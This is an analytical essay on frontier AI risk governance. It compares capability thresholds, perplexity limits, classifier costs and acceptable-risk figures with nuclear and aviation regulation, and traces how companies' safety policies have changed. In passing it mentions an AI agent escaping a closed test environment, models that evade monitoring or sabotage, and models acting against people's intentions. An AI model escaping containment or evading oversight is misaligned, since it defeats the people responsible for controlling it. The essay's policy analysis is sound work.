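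Anthropic first used the default for a release in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had ruled out the need for these safeguards in earlier models but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. That was a large improvement, but producing a working weapon takes more than a better written plan.

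The developer also decides what safeguards are required once a model crosses the threshold. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and it may have been sensible, but in most industries a regulated company cannot narrow a safety standard a week before first having to meet it.

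OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level in its framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was activating the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it applied the same reasoning to hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

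Google DeepMind's framework instead builds in caution by setting an alert threshold somewhat below each of its "critical capability levels", so that testing can trigger an alert before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. An early alert gives the developer time to prepare, but the developer still has to decide what to assume about the model afterward. If it keeps testing until it has proof that the model has reached the critical level, it loses the benefit of the early alert.

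The default has since spread to a less familiar danger, AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided to report this information, in what it calls sabotage risk reports, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

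Part of that difficulty came from the definition. The policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling productivity can speed up progress by much less than that, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. A cautious rule for unclear evidence doesn't help much if people disagree about what the evidence should show.

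### The zone of ambiguity

Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Several models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results didn't show that the risk was high either, because answering biology questions is only part of making a weapon.

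The obvious next step is to watch people do real laboratory work with and without a model. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This partly resembles the low-dose problem in radiation protection. Regulators have good evidence at high doses but poor evidence at the low doses they argue about, and AI developers can measure what a model knows but not how much it would help a real attacker. Both have to fill the gap with a standing assumption. But evidence about radiation stays relevant for longer than evidence about AI models, which keep changing. Findings about the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki still inform dose limits because human cells and gamma rays have not changed since 1945. Researchers could never have estimated how risk rises with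 dose if they had needed to start again with a new kind of radiation every six months.

The research group Epoch AI measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives Epoch's estimate of the frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. At that rate, by the end of a nine-month laboratory trial, the best models would be about 12 points ahead of the one tested. On Anthropic's version of the index, 12 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from its later reasoning model o3. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change.

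Evidence that a model is safe becomes outdated much faster than evidence that it is dangerous. A trial showing that a model gives novices little help is weak evidence about a stronger successor, but if the model helps them a great deal, the successor probably will too, unless it has better safeguards. For the newest models, research can therefore confirm the cautious assumption more easily than it can justify dropping it. Studies of something other than the model, such as how much hands-on skill a novice lacks or how well a safeguard works, are exceptions and are probably more useful than another trial of a single system. A reassuring result can still justify lifting restrictions on older and weaker models.

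Rapid progress also makes this sort of caution cheaper than it looks. If tests are accurate to within $e$ points and capabilities rise by $g$ points a year, successive models take about

$$\frac{2e}{g}$$

years to pass through the zone where nobody can tell. With an error of 8 points either way and growth of 16.6 points a year, that is about one year. A developer that follows the cautious default therefore brings in safeguards about a year earlier than one that waits for proof. LNT might impose unnecessary costs for as long as it stays in force, whereas an AI developer that adds safeguards too early will usually need them soon anyway. Faster progress shortens the period of possible overcaution, along with the time in which researchers could have settled the question. The calculation does assume that tests stay equally accurate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant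 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which would widen the zone again.

A private default is also politically weak because it binds only the company that adopts it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. If a company acts because it could not rule out that its model had reached a threshold, competitors can look at the same ambiguous tests and carry on. The NRC doesn't have to convince each nuclear plant that LNT is true, because its rules bind all of them.

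### What the safeguards cost

The best published figures on the burden of safeguards are for classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early system that cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real-world requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a successor that needed about 1% more computing power and wrongly refused about 0.05% of requests. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that is 50,000 false refusals instead of 380,000.

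That is an impressive reduction in less than a year. Ordinary users now lose almost nothing to this precaution, although the figures come from the company that sells the product, and they count refused requests rather than abandoned research. The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If one request in 1,000 came from a working biologist and all the false refusals fell on that group, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but biologists would find half of their legitimate requests blocked. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but a developer that wants to show its caution places little burden on users should publish refusal rates for biologists and security researchers separately.

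The usual remedy is to let vetted people use a model with fewer restrictions. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. In 2026, OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme through which security professionals can verify who they are. Vetting is particularly important in cybersecurity because a defender and an attacker may send the same request, for example to find a flaw in software. Vetting probably works best for large institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may do equally valuable work but find its value harder to prove.

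The default is much harder to follow at higher thresholds. Anthropic was able to introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost to the company. For later levels, it had envisaged protecting its models from the most capable state hackers, and it cites a RAND Corporation report that describes such security as "currently not possible". Under the cautious default, a developer must stop if it cannot rule out having crossed a threshold and the required safeguards do not exist. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In the same revision, it removed its commitment to pause. The "cannot rule out" default has therefore passed only a fairly mild test, since it has worked mainly where the safeguards were practical to implement.

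The third version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review the reports in certain circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, has been able to request such a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This partly answers the objection that the developer judges its own tests.

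### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Legislators needed a threshold they could check without running contested experiments, so they chose the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

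Computation is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, which is an advantage over testing a finished model. But it measures only the resources used in training. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations one year could be matched two years later with about $10^{25}$. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below California's threshold.

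On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had long assumed much higher figures. If Anthropic counts computation the way California law does, many of the most capable models of 2026 fall outside that law's definition of "frontier models". The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of them.

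Both laws include ways to revisit the threshold. The European Commission can change it by a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the change. Radiation protection has mostly lacked scheduled reviews like these. Reviews could support lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, or raising it as cheaper computing brings small companies with unremarkable models above it.

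### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would take account of better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

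$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model with lower log-perplexity predicts text better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers also call log-perplexity pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

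Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

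Unlike a capability threshold, which protects only against abilities that somebody thought to test for, a perplexity limit would also apply to abilities nobody had thought of. This resembles limiting radiation dose without knowing which diseases radiation causes, though there is even less to connect perplexity to harm. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

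OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, then took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They said OpenAI had lost ground to competitors in September by pausing work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke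 the rules.

Those details would matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year since then. Going from GPT-4.5's score of 0.876 to 0.70 would have taken eight years at the old rate, but takes less than 14 months at the new one.

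Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days after Altman and Brockman. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's older models, as scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, illustrate this:

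| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's curve, which shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anyone who relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

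Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. Even without gaming, scores are hard to compare between models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, the one that reads it as a single token averages 1.2 per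 token, while the one that splits it in two averages 0.6. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve this part of the problem.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Critics of strict chemical rules have long made the same risk-substitution argument.

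Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress if companies did respond this way. In 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, he separated the effect of better pretraining from everything else. At a fixed perplexity, their scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75% of the original pace). Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly, particularly once companies put all their effort into stages the limit doesn't cover.

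Halving the pace of AI progress could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They also worry about an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, then use them all at once when somebody lifts or breaks it. Kaplan's objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit but much weaker if it is one of several, as Pachocki proposed when he wrote of "perplexity and other measurements".

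Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they bring back the ambiguity that perplexity was supposed to avoid. The evaluation group METR examined the third measure at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative before publication, to avoid helping competitors. Kaplan also suggests placing outside auditors inside AI companies to verify such measurements. Rival companies would rely on the auditors' conclusions when deciding whether to hold back, so the auditors would need permission to show those companies, or at least a government,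 the evidence behind a close call.

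## Proposals for an acceptable level of risk from frontier AI

A developer that sets a capability threshold has decided when to add safeguards, but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place. Nuclear and aviation regulators have published figures for acceptable risk, and several people have proposed doing the same for AI. The existing figures measure different things, so they are easy to misapply.

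### The numbers in nuclear power and aviation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, treats risks as unacceptable above one level, broadly acceptable below a much lower one, and tolerable in between. The figures people usually quote for these levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. In ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), these are one person's annual risk of dying from a radiation accident at the site. ONR has stricter figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

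| Rule | What the number measures | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, one person | Annual risk of death from accidents at a site | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK nuclear, large accidents | Annual chance of an accident at a site that kills 100 or more, immediately or eventually | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million |
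| US nuclear, early deaths (1986) | Risk to people living near a plant of dying soon after a reactor accident | 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear, cancer (1986) | Risk to people living near a plant of dying from cancer it causes | 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer, or about 1 in 500,000 a year |
| US aviation | Chance of one type of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

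British law requires operators to do whatever is reasonably practicable to reduce risk, whether the risk is above or below either line. They may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and for high risks ONR starts from a cost ten times the benefit. Below the lower line, inspectors generally stop pressing for more, which relaxes regulation less than the NRC's 1990 exemption policy did. Apart from the legal dose limits, the numbers are guidance for inspectors and do not bind operators. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to complete a wider set of reforms by the end of 2027, so some of this may change.

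British regulators based their numbers on risks that people already lived with. In 1992 they judged that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Members of the public have less choice, so the regulators set the public's limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was about the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower figure, 1 in a million, was close to the risk of being electrocuted at home.

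The American goals grew out of a trial proposal that the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant, and a goal of fewer than 2. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The committee considered setting such criteria mainly a social and political task. The NRC's final policy of 1986 used the simpler 0.1% comparison, although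 many industry commenters had asked for 1%.

Aviation regulators could base their risk target on an accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore set a target of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them. The well-known figure of one in a billion per flight-hour is therefore the allowance for a single type of failure, and the risk for the whole aircraft is much higher.

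An AI developer looking for an existing risk limit to copy would find many different ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, which would explain why a limit of 1 in a million for an individual is so common. Few regulators set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits.

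### Deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or, preferably, a regulator should first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and use it to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. The main attraction is consistency, since a company that sets its thresholds for biology and hacking separately may tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. Accounting for the likelihood of harm can also loosen a threshold, because a dangerous ability may lead to little harm if few people want to misuse it or society is well defended.

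Suppose that 100 people or groups each year are capable of attempting a biological attack, and each has a 1% chance of trying. Without AI, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a new model raises this to 1%. The model then adds

$$100 \times 0.01 \times (0.01 - 0.001) = 0.009\ \text{successful attacks a year}$$

or about one every 110 years. If the limit is 0.0001 a year, the developer needs safeguards that cut the added rate ninetyfold. Anthropic's early classifiers reduced successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards about twentyfold in automated tests. The same reduction here would leave the added rate at more than four times the limit, so the developer would need other protections as well.

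The same calculation can convert the risk limit into a capability threshold. A model with no safeguards could raise the chance of success from 0.1% to no more than 0.11%. A trial would need about 1.6 million participants in each group to detect such a small difference reliably, just as the cancers caused by a millirem of radiation are too few to distinguish from the background rate. In practice, a developer would have to base its capability threshold on something testable, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step, and use the risk model mainly to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

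All the inputs are guesses, and errors in them multiply. This table shows the result if the number of actors, the chance of an attempt and the added chance of success are each a third of their value in the example, or each triple it.

| Inputs | Added attacks a year | Reduction needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All three divided by 3 | 0.00033 | about 3-fold |
| As in the example | 0.009 | 90-fold |
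| All three multiplied by 3 | 0.243 | 2,430-fold |

Tripling each of the three inputs multiplies the estimate by 27, and dividing each by three lowers it by the same factor, so the highest estimate is 729 times the lowest. Independent errors would partly cancel, as they do with layers of caution, but these errors may not be independent. An analyst who underestimates how many capable people are hostile will probably also underestimate how often they attack.

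The limit of 0.0001 in this example is lenient. It matches ONR's upper figure for one person's risk of death, but a successful biological attack could kill far more than 100 people. ONR's upper figure for accidents on that scale is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. Using that figure would raise the required reduction from 90-fold to 900-fold. If ten developers with similar models had to share the allowance equally, each would need a 9,000-fold reduction.

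A risk limit also has to specify which dangers it covers and over what period. American regulators used to limit the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the permitted total almost unchanged. A government that set separate limits for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks would similarly have to check their total. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would suit a company's business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop.

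### Risk models, the EU code and a stricter limit

Since 2024, researchers have begun to estimate the inputs that such calculations need. Ziosi and colleagues cite several 2025 efforts to link capability thresholds to quantitative risk levels and specific scenarios, including one that adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on hacking tests, and a computer simulation combined the estimates.

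Cybercrime is a sensible place to start, because attacks are common enough that researchers can eventually check some of the estimates against real events. Accurate estimates for cybercrime would be weaker support for a model of biological attacks, because there have been hardly any such attacks to check it against.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes part of this approach a duty for developers that sign its safety chapter. The code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, normally in terms of capabilities, and justify how they use those tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do, the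 model may become more capable after testing, and safeguards may work less well than expected. In the biological example, a developer that thought its safeguards might be three times weaker than they looked would aim for a 270-fold reduction instead of a 90-fold one.

The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers may include risk estimates in their tiers but need not, so they could comply without stating a probability. The safety margin is also hard to judge without a stated limit that the risk must stay below.

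Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a much stricter limit for the worst case, an annual chance of human extinction of no more than about 1 in 100 million. In a population of 8 billion, that is still 80 expected deaths a year. The added risk to any one person is a hundred times smaller than the risk ONR considers broadly acceptable, so Russell's limit is cautious but not unreasonable by the standards regulators apply to individuals.

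Rules for large accidents can give limits far lower than Russell's 1 in 100 million. Dutch nuclear regulators reduce the permitted probability a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, starting from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths. Extended to 8 billion deaths, their formula would give a limit of about $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ a year. The Dutch wrote it for power plants, and no calculation about AI could establish a probability that small. Nobody can currently establish that a model meets Russell's limit either. If a government required developers to prove it, the rule would ban any model that might plausibly pose the risk, at least until methods of proof improved. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should then argue for the ban as well as for the number.

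### What developers have stated so far

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

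The companies scored especially low on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, although it had refused to sign the EU's code, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company gave both a severity of harm and the probability it would tolerate. OpenAI and xAI, for example, defined severity but gave no probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals of their own, because it considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

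Stelling and colleagues also found no company with a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Without such a target, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's safeguards provide anything close to the ninetyfold reduction in the example.

These scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, not how carefully they behaved, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The scorers worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the framework the criteria come from and had contributed to the policy of G42, the company that came third. A different panel might well have ranked the companies differently. But readers can confirm that the probabilities are missing without relying on anyone's scoring.

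### Risk compared with what?

Many developers judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. In the biological example, this means subtracting the 0.1% chance of success that attackers would have without AI. Judging marginal risk is reasonable for dangers that existed before AI, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

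Developers choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A model may help an attacker much more than a search engine does, but barely more than a rival's model released last month. Both comparisons can be accurate, so a company can publish the one that makes its model look safer.

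A moving baseline also lets the total risk grow unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. In the example, the limit allows each new model to raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. If every developer measures from the most dangerous model already available, 90 releases could raise that chance from 0.1% to 1% without anyone breaking the limit. Twelve companies that each release three models a year could reach 1% in two and a half years. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. Their rule works because it stops safety from getting worse, whereas a developer that matches the most dangerous AI model on the market may be following a standard that is deteriorating.

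Developers are right that withholding one more model will prevent few attacks if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But each company can make that argument about the others, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each then behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A regulator could address this by setting the baseline at a date before capable models were available and limiting the total increase in risk since then. Marginal risk would still be useful for deciding which model to restrict first, but it would not be enough to show that the risk from all models combined is acceptable.

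### Objections to putting a number on it

The most serious objection is that nobody has base rates. Aviation regulators could count crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. Supporters reply that reactor analysts also had to estimate accidents that had never happened. But most proposed thresholds for AI misuse concern people who would deliberately try to defeat safety systems, unlike equipment failures in a reactor. ONR itself does not use its numerical framework for security decisions, reasoning that an "intelligent adversary" acts in ways that do not suit numerical estimates.

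For security, ONR considers the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how bad the consequences could be. AI developers could do the same by naming the kinds of attackers their safeguards must stop and hiring people to imitate them. They would still be accepting the risk from any attackers they left out, such as the best-funded state hackers. A rough probability would at least show how large that risk is.

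Critics also worry about false precision. A company might announce a risk of 0.009 a year when the true risk could be 27 times higher or lower, and readers might mistake the figure for a measurement. British regulators similarly warned in 1992 that people should not take a calculated chance of one in a million literally when it comes to reactors. Even a very uncertain estimate can be useful. Every row of the table above exceeds the limit, so the developer needs additional safeguards under any of those assumptions, but it can't tell from the table whether a tenfold reduction would be enough.

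For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They also recognise that committing to a threshold in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was acceptable, but gives it more reason to produce a low estimate. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person can adjust the final estimate. Because the inputs are so uncertain, a regulator would probably also need to make its own estimates.

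The last objection is that no one has the authority to choose the acceptable level of risk. A company profits from the risk and imposes it on people who never agreed to it, so its choice has little legitimacy. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators would be more legitimate. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought public or outside guidance on how much risk to accept. The NRC at least took public comments on its safety goals and then chose a stricter figure than much of the industry wanted.

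Even a national regulator would have limited authority here, because a pandemic that began with one country's AI model would kill people around the world. Aviation poses a milder version of this problem because aircraft cross borders, so governments agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. AI has no equivalent body. Until it does, a government that limits the risk its developers may impose will be deciding for many people abroad who cannot vote it out. If it sets no limit, the companies will decide how much risk those people face.

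## Why nuclear rules tightened while voluntary AI commitments loosened

AI companies have mostly set their own limits on risk, in policies they can rewrite. Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, lost several of its strongest promises between 2023 and 2026. Nuclear plants, meanwhile, spent decades reducing radiation doses further below the legal limits. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because it compares changes in what AI companies promised with changes in what nuclear plants did.

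### Falling doses under fixed limits

Legal dose limits in the United States have barely changed since 1991, and most of the tightening has come from reducing doses that were already below the limits. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) annual exposure reports, the average nuclear plant worker with a measurable dose received a little under 1 rem in 1973 and about 0.16 rem in 2007. The collective dose per reactor fell from about 790 person-rem in 1980 to 97 in 2007. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC also distinguishes the limits from how they are applied, and says the main problem is "not the standards themselves, but their implementation".

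### What Anthropic promised and what it kept

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, traces how the exception to this commitment grew. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

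Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in under three years. The main changes went in both directions:

| Version | Stricter or more open | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | | Six months between rounds of testing instead of three; wider exception for competitors' behaviour |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
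| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; public list of safety goals; new category for sabotage by AI models | No promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Oversight trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | |

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made the largest changes. Anthropic had planned to protect its more capable models against theft by states, but the new version turned this protection into a recommendation to the whole industry. It also replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. The lower of the old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which the company had found increasingly hard to rule out two weeks earlier.

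Anthropic promised to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that pass its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do, and to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. In its new Risk Reports, it also covers some models that it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead with them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added security recommendations and measures against deceptive models to its framework, but said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.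 It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Within about six months, all three companies had written competitors' behaviour into their policies. But Google DeepMind also tightened its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some internal uses.

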